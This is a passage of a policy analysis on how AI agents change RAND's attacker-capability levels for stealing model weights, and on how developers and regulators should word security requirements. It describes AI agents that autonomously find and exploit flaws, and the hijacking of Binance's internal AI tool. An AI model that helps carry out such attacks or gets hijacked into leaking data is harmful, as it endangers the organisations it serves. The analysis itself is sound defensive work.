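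Major infrastructure is harder to replace with AI. An OC3 team may have spent years building servers and channels that hide its activity, and Irregular's evasion scores provide little evidence that current models can substitute for them.

AI also helps much less with attacks that depend on people, such as bribery and extortion. A model can write a persuasive message, but the attacker still needs money for the bribe or a threat the employee believes. Of the 14 attack vectors that first become feasible at OC3, only about six can be carried out entirely from a computer. The others involve staff, suppliers, buildings or equipment.

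A lone attacker with good agents may equal an OC3 team in software attacks and remain at OC2 in everything else. "OC3, software only" describes this attacker more accurately than "OC3", and the company can use the label to identify which of its SL3 defences the attacker will test. Agents can't turn an outsider into an OC3 insider, because the insider's level depends on access that the employer has already given.

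### Estimates across nine scenarios

The SaferAI study of December 2025 gives a good reason not to turn these examples into a simple rule, such as adding one level whenever the attacker uses AI. Its nine scenarios, labeled by OC level, show no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

Murray and colleagues chose the scenarios with four cybersecurity experts. They estimated the yearly damage in each scenario with little or no AI use, and one expert with relevant knowledge checked each estimate. They then asked how the four factors behind that damage, from the number of attackers to the harm per attack, would change if attackers used AI with a given score on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

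Nine human experts answered this question for one scenario. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, which are language models instructed to answer as specialists would. One human expert reviewed the simulated estimates for implausible values.

The AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were significantly higher still at "saturation", where AI can reliably do every task in both sets of tests. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more harmful.

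Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift", an increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift", and the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims "target uplift". Under the capability reading, only efficacy and target uplift can change an operation's level. If AI lets a gang launch ten times as many attacks of the same quality, the gang does more damage, but each attack stays at its old level.

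The study assigns OC levels to scenarios and then estimates what AI adds to them. The level describes the attacker without AI help, so a ransomware scenario labelled OC3 keeps that label even if AI makes the gang far more effective. A number taken from that scenario is best described as applying to "an OC3 attacker plus AI", because the assisted operation might belong at a different level.

The simulated experts are the weakest part of the evidence. In the scenario where they could be compared with human experts, their probability estimates closely followed the humans', but they often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. They predicted less total risk than the humans did, and the gap grew as the test tasks got harder. If they behaved the same way in the other scenarios, the study's risk totals there are lower than human experts would have given. The humans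 also disagreed widely with one another about quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the finding that AI helped in seven scenarios is safer to cite than the size of any increase.

The estimates for 2025 systems are also out of date. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a different test of the ability to exploit software flaws. Together with the Mythos Preview results on expert tasks and the Zero Energy runs, this suggests that the best closed models are now at or beyond the study's saturation case. None of these results is a Cybench or BountyBench score, so they don't show precisely how far the models have moved along the study's scale, but they do show that someone using the study in late 2026 should start with the saturation estimates. Those estimates stop at the hardest tasks in the two test sets, so they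 are the same for a model that barely finishes those tasks and one that can also take over Zero Energy.

### What attackers have done so far

Reports from real incidents are less dramatic. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined AI with software designed for authorised security testing. The NCSC found these attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but did not see attackers exploiting new kinds of weakness. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

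The NCSC's wording could support opposite conclusions about whether the tools raise an operation's OC level. It wrote that the tools provide "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", and also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the attacker can attempt the same things as before but succeeds more often. The capability reading is based on the chance of success, so faster and more thorough attacks can move an operation up a level without any new technique.

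Most of the incidents probably still belong at OC1 or OC2. In RAND's 2024 table, exploiting known flaws with available fixes was feasible for OC1 attackers, and applying the fixes would have stopped these attacks. The rise in attacks looks more like volume uplift than many amateurs reaching OC3. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly says that AI will probably increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency while leaving their goals much the same.

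The evidence may over-represent less capable attacks, because the NCSC sees the incidents that victims detect and report. The NCSC described current tools as noisy, so easy to notice, and warned that future ones might not be. These reports could miss an operation that combined the skill shown in Zero Energy with better evasion.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, which an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike had presented at a conference. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, and the model found and used a weakness within 90 minutes. The attacker contributed almost no skill, time or staff, so the operation is OC1 on the spending reading. On the capability reading, the level depends on how well protected the organisation was. If an OC1 professional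 could have found the same weakness in a few days, the operation is OC1 on that reading too, even though the model was much faster.

AI also weakens two clues investigators have used to judge an attacker. Custom tools used to suggest a team with developers and money, but an agent can now produce them for a lone attacker. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build custom software for each attack. Knowing which tool an attacker used may not help either, because Martin reported an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same AI hacking framework.

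Part of the difference between Zero Energy and these incidents comes from the models attackers can get. The NCSC found them using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same lag in *The Epoch Brief* in October. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag had grown again.

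Open models trail closed ones by less in general ability than in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. That figure is the wrong measure of an attacker's skill because a model can catch up in writing or mathematics without catching up in hacking.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the cyber lag stays between four and seven months, an open model with similar hacking skill would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could come sooner, because GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy and was already out in October. It could also take longer. AISI warned that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce closed models' large jumps since April 2026.

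Once such a model exists, the safeguards condition in the Zero Energy test will no longer protect anyone, because the model's users can remove its safeguards and run it where no company monitors them. The other conditions will still apply. Until such a model exists, an assessor should ask which model an ordinary attacker could have used on the date of the attack. For most amateurs that is an open model several months behind the frontier, but for someone with illegally resold access it may be a much newer one.

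## Re-estimating OC4 and OC5 when the attacker uses AI

An AI agent gives an attacker labour and technical skill. Those make up most of what the outside teams at OC1 to OC3 have, so an agent can replace a large part of such a team. OC4 and OC5 teams also have resources that no AI company sells, such as protection from prosecution and the ability to tap phone networks. A criminal group with the best model of late 2026 may match an OC4 team at hacking but still be far behind it in these other resources.

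### What the definitions require

An operation belongs at OC4 if it is roughly comparable to RAND's OC4 team, so no single attribute of that team is strictly required. But RAND's wording gives some attributes more weight than others. RAND includes access to state resources in the team's description but mentions states only in the examples. It introduces legal cover and interception with "such as", so they are typical state resources, and an operation could rely on a different one.

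| Element | Place in the definition | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Part of the team | Most of the work done at a computer |
| Experience in "a variety of relevant professions" | Part of the team; spying and physical operations are typical examples | Technical expertise, and desk work for the other professions |
| State resources | Part of the team; legal cover and interception are typical examples | Nothing directly |
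| Vast or state-level infrastructure | Part of the team | New tools and upkeep |
| Access developed over decades (OC5 only) | Part of the team | New ways in through software |
| A state sponsor | Typical example | Nothing |

If an operation lacks something the team has, the assessor should ask how much it would have helped against this target. Having no burglars or spies matters little if the group can reach the weights entirely over the internet, but it matters a great deal if the company keeps them on an isolated network in a guarded building. An operation that depended on state resources is still at least OC4, no matter how much of the work an AI did.

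### From OC3 to OC4

Labour is the easiest difference to close. The OC4 team of a hundred people works about 208,000 hours in a year. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the OC3 budget of $1 million would buy about 92,000 hours of agent work. An agent that did slightly more than two hours of human work per hour would therefore give a criminal gang with that budget as much labour as the OC4 team. The agent would have to work about seven times as fast as a person for an OC4 budget to buy as much labour as the OC5 team provides.

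Nobody has measured these ratios against real companies, but both look achievable. The weaker assumption is that thousands of agent runs combine into a larger effort. A hundred people can divide an operation among themselves, but thousands of agents attacking one company may mostly repeat each other's work. They are also more likely to set off an alarm.

AI agents can't give attackers legal cover, but they reduce how much of it attackers need. If five criminals with agents can replace a hundred in a year-long operation against one company, the police have only five people to arrest or turn into informants. Those five still need a safe place to live, which a government that protects its hackers can provide for as long as the operation lasts. AI therefore makes large operations less dangerous for criminals, but not as safe as they are for a state.

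For interception, however, AI helps states much more than criminals. A model can translate and sort millions of messages, but only for someone who already has them. A state that taps a phone network has probably always collected more messages than its analysts could read, while criminals have few to sort.

Physical operations and spying still need people on site. Most of the attack vectors that first become feasible at OC4 are of this kind, so a group without state backing should be rated no higher than "OC4, software only" on the basis of its AI agents alone.

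### Zero-days at scale

Even that label requires a large supply of zero-days. A state can get that supply through a reporting law like China's or, as RAND suggested, through secret access to discussions among experts. A third way is to use AI to search for flaws directly.

The number of flaws recorded in 2026 shows how much easier that search has become. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for the year by November 13. A rival count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new flaws to searches with AI.

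These totals count publicly listed flaws, so they don't measure anyone's secret supply. They also include many flaws that attackers never use. VulnCheck finds that the exploited share is stable at about 1.4 percent, so a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670.

Google's count also rose, though it is much smaller, presumably because its criteria are stricter. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google found 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attributed the rise to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into working exploits, and did not see a flood of new zero-days. In July, a VulnCheck researcher also thought that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*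 (Poireault, 2026). So far, then, attackers have mostly become faster at exploiting flaws that are already public, and even an OC1 team could exploit such flaws in 2024.

The backlog of unfixed flaws is more relevant to OC4. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also acknowledges that people struggle to check and fix flaws as fast as models find them.

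RAND gave 50 zero-days as an example of a large supply. Many of the 4,866 flaws may be minor, or in software that no AI company uses, but someone with all the unpublished reports would probably have more than 50 useful ones. A state can order researchers in its territory to hand over such reports. A criminal group would have to steal them, but it would then have a large supply of zero-days without having found any itself.

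AI also shortens the time a zero-day stays secret, because defenders use it to search the same software. In a steady state, an attacker's supply is the number of zero-days found each year multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. An attacker who finds ten a year and keeps each for five years holds about 50. If AI raises that to 50 a year but defenders find each flaw after a year, the attacker still holds about 50. A gang that finds two a year, each also lasting a year, holds about two.

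Having dozens of secret flaws therefore still suggests that an attacker is OC4, though less strongly than in 2024. An assessor should also check that the flaws were still secret when the attacker used them, because an AI agent can build an exploit from a new fix within hours, and the resulting attack can look much the same to the victim.

### Was the HAWK attack OC5 expertise?

The main new requirement at OC5 is expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art" in several professions. A result Anthropic published on July 28, 2026 seems to challenge the idea that only a large state programme could have such expertise. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on HAWK, a method for digitally signing messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

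The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38.

One person working for about a week would fit OC2, but the spending points to OC3, since it was ten times the OC2 budget and a tenth of the OC3 budget. "OC5 expertise at OC3 cost" is therefore accurate about the cost but not the expertise, because the result was not years ahead of the public state of the art and covered only one profession.

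Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) has the best evidence on the size of the lead. Daan van Gent, who had been working towards an attack with a colleague, thought in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human reached similar results later the same week, but that person may have known that an attack existed, which makes finding one easier, so the timing doesn't prove that the lead was only a few days. Anthropic had told the designers in June, so its lead over the public was at least four weeks.

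Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes the attack as a thorough application of the field's existing tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics. Ducas made the related point that the final step is often easier than working out where to look. These points are a fair objection to calling the result OC5 expertise, but a weak one to calling it expert work, because years of human review had missed the step.

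At SL4, where the expected attacker is OC4, RAND assumes that defenders may face capabilities "years ahead of public knowledge". Even a long lead in cryptography therefore wouldn't by itself distinguish an OC5 team from an OC4 one.

The $100,000 also leaves out several costs and steps.

- It covers the use of the model but not its development. Anthropic had already paid for that, much as a state has already paid for its tools before an operation begins.
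- It is the price of a success. Anthropic also searched for attacks on other schemes, and some of those searches produced only small improvements. Someone planning a search would have to budget for the disappointing ones too.
- It leaves out much of the checking. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack to confirm that it worked. For a second result, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, the model needed a week and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.
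- It doesn't include an operation. Nobody had deployed HAWK, the attack remained impractical against larger keys, and there was no company to break into.

In 2024, RAND expected that only a few capable states could break the encryption that other systems depend on. The HAWK result doesn't refute that, because no systems depended on HAWK. Candidate schemes can also be broken without AI or a state's help. Anthropic mentions that SIKE, an earlier candidate, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

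The designers withdrew HAWK soon after the attack became public. If an intelligence agency had found the weakness first and kept it secret while HAWK became a standard, the same attack could have given the agency a lead of many years. Whether knowledge meets the OC5 standard therefore depends partly on who else is looking for it and whether the finder publishes it. AI makes it harder to assume that nobody else is looking.

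### The standard that moves

The knowledge that satisfies the expertise clause changes over time. Knowledge that would have qualified in 2024 stops qualifying once someone publishes it, as happened with differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s. The OC5 budget, by contrast, is $1 billion in both of RAND's reports.

Publicly known AI capabilities in cryptanalysis are now advancing quickly. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four theoretical papers by unreleased Claude models on lattices, the mathematical structures behind many quantum-resistant schemes. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes the most prominent result, a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind two existing US standards faster than any known method as keys grow. An independent group of 21 cryptographers found no practical threat. The attack would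 need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions in use.

That result would not help an attacker today, but it matters here because it is public. Any agency that had secretly known about the algorithm lost that part of its lead when the result was published, even though its own abilities did not get worse. The other three papers increased confidence in schemes built on less structured lattices, which is also knowledge that an agency might have had to itself.

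Faster research makes the word "years" harder to apply. Suppose an agency is *L* years ahead of public research, measured at the pace of research before AI, and that AI speeds up the agency's research by a factor *s* and public research by a factor *p*. After *t* years, its lead, measured the same way, is *L* + (*s* − *p*)*t*, as long as the agency stays ahead. If the agency starts five years ahead and keeps to the old pace while public research goes three times as fast, it loses its lead in two and a half years.

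If the agency also worked three times as fast, it would keep its whole lead in knowledge. But the public would need only 20 months to learn what the agency knows today, so the agency would no longer be five years ahead. A strict reader could say it no longer met the OC5 standard, though its advantage over a defender would be as large as before. A better test is how much the attacker knew that defenders couldn't have known during the operation.

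The other parts of the definitions respond to AI in different ways.

| Part of the definition | Does it move? | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Headcounts, durations and budgets | No | The same money buys more work each year |
| "Years ahead of the (public) state of the art" | Yes, with public knowledge | Old secrets stop counting sooner |
| State resources | The category is fixed, but its contents change with laws and networks | States can use more of what they collect |
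| "More than 100 times per year" at OC4 | The wording is fixed, but the true number can rise | States can run more operations with the same staff |
| "Handful" of top-priority operations at OC5 | It follows each state's priorities | Many lower-priority operations may have as much labour as the OC5 team |

For this reason, an assessor can keep the OC5 team's 2024 staff, budget and tools, but should compare the attacker's expertise with what was public on the date of the attack. Otherwise, the best way to keep the comparison consistent would be to hold the whole team at its 2024 level. An attack in 2026 doesn't show OC5 expertise if its method was published in a journal between 2024 and the attack, even if only a few agencies could have carried it out in 2024.

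### More operations a year

Of RAND's figures, the one for how often top states can run OC4 operations depends most directly on the cost of labour. Suppose a state has 10,000 people for these operations and each operation needs 100 of them for a year. The state can run 100 operations a year. If AI agents take over the work of 70 people in each team, the same staff can run 333.

The gain has a limit because agents can't take over every job. If 30 of the 100 people recruit informants, enter buildings or make decisions that the state won't leave to a machine, the team can do the work of at most 333 people, even if the agents cost nothing. Other bottlenecks could lower that limit. Each operation may need a senior official's approval, and each use of a valuable zero-day risks exposing it.

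"More than 100" would still be true if the number of OC4 operations a year rose to 333, but anyone who read it as an estimate would be too low by a factor of three. If a state spread these operations evenly across 1,000 organisations, the chance that a given one was targeted in a year would rise from 10 to 33 percent. States don't choose targets evenly, and an AI company is probably already near the top of the list, so the increase would matter most to the suppliers and smaller AI companies that were not worth a hundred people's time before.

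### What AI did in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea. The case involves a state, a huge sum and an AI tool, and each could lead an assessor to choose the wrong OC level.

Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI, so on his account AI mattered because Binance had it.

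If Segal is right, the AI tool should be counted as a weakness in the target's defences, like an employee with too many permissions, and not as one of the attacker's resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had similarly warned in July that internal AI tools with broad access could reveal restricted information to unauthorised people. An assessor who counted the tool as AI assistance would credit it with labour it didn't do and underestimate how many months people spent on the operation.

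None of the steps in these accounts clearly required state resources. Ten experienced criminals could hold sham interviews and prepare for several months, so OC3 is the lowest level that fits, and OC4 is the next most plausible. Evidence of intercepted messages, or of a staff much larger than ten, would establish OC4. The FBI's attribution makes such evidence more likely to exist, but it isn't enough to establish OC4 by itself.

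The sum stolen doesn't help estimate the attackers' level either. It depended on what Binance held and how its systems worked, and a lucky OC3 operation could have stolen as much. The attackers could in principle use the $6.3 billion to pay for six more operations at the OC5 ceiling. But they couldn't quickly buy access that takes decades to develop, so a state with an OC5 budget may still be unable to run an OC5 operation.

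### Whether states keep their lead

The cheaper labour described so far could suggest that criminals are catching up with states. The opposing view is that states also use AI, have more to use it on, and will stay as far ahead as they were.

There is good evidence for part of this. In 2011 the NSA had enough staff to make full use of only about one in eight of the machines on which it had implants. It was short of labour, which AI agents supply. With enough labour, it could have made full use of about eight times as many machines without breaking into any new ones. A criminal group with the same agents would first have to gain access to machines.

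Some states also see new results early. Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of its July findings, and The Hacker News reports that it did so again with the November papers. A few weeks' notice is much shorter than a lead of years, but it would be useful if a later result affected a system that people rely on. Agencies with their own cryptographers can also check what a model produces. Cryptography Engineering argues that checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing plausible results than correct ones.

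The argument is weaker for attacks that need only software. If a company's defences would fail against the hacking skill of a 2024 OC4 team, a gang that reaches that skill can get in, however much states have improved since. Gangs and states may both now be above the level the company prepared for, even if the gap between them is as wide as ever.

The OC levels compare an operation with a reference team, not with other attackers, so criminals and states can both move up the scale. Criminals have probably moved closer to the 2024 OC4 team in software. AI has probably also increased states' lead in interception, spying and long-held access, because it makes assets that criminals don't have more useful. No public test measures this second effect because the assets are secret.

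RAND defined no level above OC5, so the scale cannot show how much work AI adds to an operation at that level. At the Zero Energy price, $1 billion would buy about 44,000 person-years of agent work, compared with roughly 3,000 person-years of human work in the OC5 team. An operation of that size would get the same label as one that barely exceeded OC4. For a suspected OC5 operation, the assessor should therefore record the amount of agent work as well as the level, and list separately any state resources and earlier access the operation relied on.

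## Writing a security requirement that names an OC level

Someone writing a security requirement has to decide in advance how to classify attacks that could fit two OC levels, because after a breach the company and its regulator may each prefer the level that suits them. An assessor who can't decide between two levels for a past attack can record both.

### Where a short promise fails

Suppose an AI developer makes its regulator this promise:

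> We will protect our model weights against OC3 attackers.

Ten criminals then spend four months and $800,000 attacking the developer. They use AI agents throughout and copy the weights without bribing anyone or entering a building. Investigators estimate that RAND's OC4 team, with the tools available in 2024, would have had about the same chance of success. The regulator counts the people and the money and concludes that the developer failed to stop an OC3 operation. The developer replies that the attack was as capable as an OC4 operation, so the promise didn't cover it.

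RAND's wording supports the developer's capability reading better than the regulator's spending reading. But under the capability reading, the developer is excused for a theft by the kind of gang that the promise seemed to be about. Before the breach, the developer had an incentive to prefer the spending reading, because attackers look weaker when only their staff and money are counted, and cheaper defences then seem sufficient. If the promise isn't specific about which reading applies, the developer can use the spending reading when it buys its defences and the capability reading when they fail.

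To prevent this, a requirement has to state five things:

1. the level, with any limit on it, such as "software only"
2. the reading that decides an operation's level
3. the date the requirement takes effect, and the year of the reference team's tools
4. the AI systems that attackers may be using
5. whether insiders count, and how much access they may have

It also needs a pass mark. A better version might read:

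> From 1 March 2027, the developer must be able to stop outsiders from copying the weights of its most capable model. This covers operations up to OC3, and up to OC4 if the attack uses only software. An operation's level is that of the least capable RAND reference team, equipped as in early 2024, that would have about the same chance of success. The regulator chose these levels for a criminal group of ten using the best AI systems that anyone could buy or download on 1 December 2026, with safeguards removed. It will review the levels every six months. The developer must also be able to stop any employee acting alone, whatever their access. In each case, the developer must stop at least nine in ten attempts by an independent tester.

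| | Short promise | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Level | OC3 for every kind of attack | OC3, and OC4 for software |
| Reading | Each side can pick its own | Capability |
| Date | Could mean 2024 tools or today's | 2024 tools; in force from March 2027 |
| AI | Not mentioned | Best available in December 2026 |
| Insiders | Part of RAND's OC3, but easy to overlook | Covered, with a separate test |
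| Pass mark | Unclear whether one theft breaks the promise | Nine in ten |

In this draft, the regulator uses the AI assumption only to help choose the levels. A criminal group of ten would require OC3 without AI, but the regulator judged that AI would let the group match the OC4 team in software, and raised that part of the requirement. The reference teams are still assumed to use their 2024 tools.

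The better version covers the ten criminals even if everyone accepts the developer's account of their capability. One theft still wouldn't prove a violation, because a developer that stops nine in ten attempts will sometimes fail to stop one, so the regulator would need tests. To be 95 percent confident that the developer stops at least nine in ten attempts, a tester would have to make 29 independent attempts without success. At the full OC3 budget, that would cost up to $29 million. The same number of AI agent runs would cost about $4,900 at the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, but they would test only software, and runs of one model tend to fail for the same reasons. A realistic test would probably combine many agent runs with one or two human operations, and leave the rest to the tester's judgement.

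Private testers would struggle even more with a full OC4 requirement, because they can't tap phone networks or offer their staff legal cover. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how seven American compliance schemes enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power and health care. Under their strictest model for AI, Congress would authorise a regulator to set goals for protection against states, and the government would carry out independent penetration testing. They expect this model to provide the most security and to burden developers the most.

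### How the promises weaken towards SL5

A regulator could copy RAND's wording for the matching security level instead of setting a pass mark. That wording gets weaker at higher levels, though not evenly. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations.

RAND uses the word "most" at SL2, SL4 and SL5 but not at SL1 or SL3. Taken literally, SL3 is therefore a stronger claim about criminal syndicates than SL2 is about lone professionals. RAND doesn't explain the difference, which may just be loose drafting. Its experts disagreed about how much the SL3 measures would stop, so the missing word isn't a reliable sign of extra confidence.

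"Most" also covers a wide range of outcomes. Suppose states direct five OC4 operations a year at one developer, each with the same independent chance of success.

| Share of operations the developer stops | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 60% | 92% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 98% | 10% |

All three developers stop most of the operations, but the first will almost certainly lose its weights within the year. Even the nine-in-ten pass mark in the draft above would be too low for a developer that expected this many serious attempts. A regulator that cares about the yearly risk should first estimate the number of attempts and then use it to set the pass mark.

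The SL5 wording is also weak because it describes what someone could plausibly claim about a system. That was honest in 2024, when RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5. But if the wording became a legal requirement, a developer could satisfy it with a plausible argument that later turned out to be wrong. The regulator would at least need to specify who judges the argument and what evidence it must contain.

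People also tend to drop these qualifications when they summarise the levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's wording in full, but they introduce their own five levels as each "designed to thwart" the OC level with the same number. In their method chapter, they describe the levels as sets of measures "sufficient to mitigate" the matching threats. Anyone who drafts a requirement from such a summary will ask for more than RAND thought the measures could deliver.

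### What developers have adopted

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) ties the company's numbered security levels to RAND's goals and principles but not to RAND's lists of concrete measures. The company notes that RAND never meant those lists as a complete standard. Leaving them out is reasonable, since specific measures go out of date faster than goals do. But it is harder for an outsider to check whether a company would defeat an OC3 operation than whether it has installed a listed measure.

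For models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", a level that RAND never defined. It starts from SL2 and adds measures, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response, against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. These are roughly the attackers in OC3, but Security Level 2+ includes no commitment to stop them. The company recommends SL3, which should likely thwart them, only for models that have substantially sped up AI development.

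The company doesn't ask for more in the case of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because, it argues, people with low to medium resources would gain the most from such a model, and they are unlikely to threaten the weights as seriously as "OC3 groups as defined by RAND". The argument holds only if such people can't use AI to reach OC3 in software attacks, which was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now. It also leaves out a more capable thief who steals the weights and then publishes or sells them.

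A member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new level in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, noting that earlier versions had recommended only SL2 for these models. In the same commentary, they criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. For example, Google DeepMind can accept a lower security level than it recommends if it judges the existing security adequate, such as when it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

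The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. For the weapons case, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, known as ASL-3. In 2025 it described the security part of ASL-3 as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors", which identifies the attackers by type but doesn't specify their budget or skill. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3.

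The recommendation for automated research also sets a security level that would be too low for the attacker it describes. Anthropic wants a strong argument that theft won't help even teams backed by "top-tier states" to cause a catastrophe. Weights that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such a state's top-priority operations, which are OC5, but the recommended level, SL4, should only stop most OC4 operations. The policy does allow the required security to depend on the strongest plausible attackers, so a reader could argue for more than SL4.

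The same recommendation goes further than RAND on insiders. It calls for developers to guard against malicious employees with "maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, whereas RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior researcher. Anthropic also describes the resources of one attacker, a "well-resourced team" with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. But that team is using the model to build a weapon, and a different team might steal the weights, so a requirement about theft would need its own description of the attacker.

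Most other policies are vaguer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compiles the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. These mostly concern people who would misuse a model, but they show how precisely companies describe attackers. Only Google DeepMind's policy named an OC level. OpenAI's, from April 2025, referred to "professional hackers" and "terrorists". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers at all. Zhang asks what "well-resourced" or "expert" means in such documents, and whether an evaluation should give an attacker five tries or a hundred.

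The coding company Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions, a talented undergraduate in computer science who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Even this doesn't fit neatly into one OC level, because the undergraduate has the staff of OC1 or OC2, the time and money of OC3, and possibly less security experience than the OC2 professional. If the undergraduate spends the money on AI, the level depends almost entirely on which AI.

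### What regulators have adopted

Vague wording matters more now that regulators rely on these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. According to METR (2025), a research nonprofit, the Code requires this framework to be "state-of-the-art", meaning beyond best practice. That standard rises as the industry improves, but it compares a developer with its peers, and a developer ahead of all its peers could still be unable to stop an OC4 operation.

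California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promises only "appropriate" security, it is hard to show that it has broken that promise, so the law may encourage vague drafting. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to answer the same five questions about attackers in its framework.

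Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could already have written much better frameworks. The scores predate the 2026 policies and measure what companies wrote down, which may be less than what they do.

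### The unchanged definitions of 2026

RAND's OC definitions still don't mention AI. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them, along with the wording of the security levels, and credited both to the 2024 report. Yet their analysis of their 2025 workshop included a category for attacks that use autonomous agents, and they write that their assessments will need revisiting as capabilities advance.

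The reprint keeps RAND's two reports comparable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might choose level 4 for its model weights and level 2 for its techniques, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. That choice makes sense only if OC4 and OC2 mean the same thing in both reports. Because of the reprint, policies written since 2024, including Google DeepMind's, also still refer to a definition that readers can look up.

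The drawback is that someone who first reads the definitions in a 2026 report may assume that the teams have 2026 tools. Suppose a company's defences would stop a ten-person team with 2024 tools four times in five, but would stop the same team with current AI only half the time. Readers of the same definition would then disagree about whether the company can likely thwart OC3, depending on which tools they assumed.

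Keeping the figures was probably still right, since readers can correct for old tools once they know the date. RAND could have avoided most of the problem by adding a sentence giving the year of the teams' tools.

### Four ways to repair the scale

Until RAND adds such a sentence, people who write requirements have to fix the omission themselves, and each of their four main options causes a new problem.

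| Repair | Main advantage | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the figures and reclassify operations | Existing security levels stay valid | The lower levels could empty |
| Revise the figures | Budgets match current prices | Old documents change meaning |
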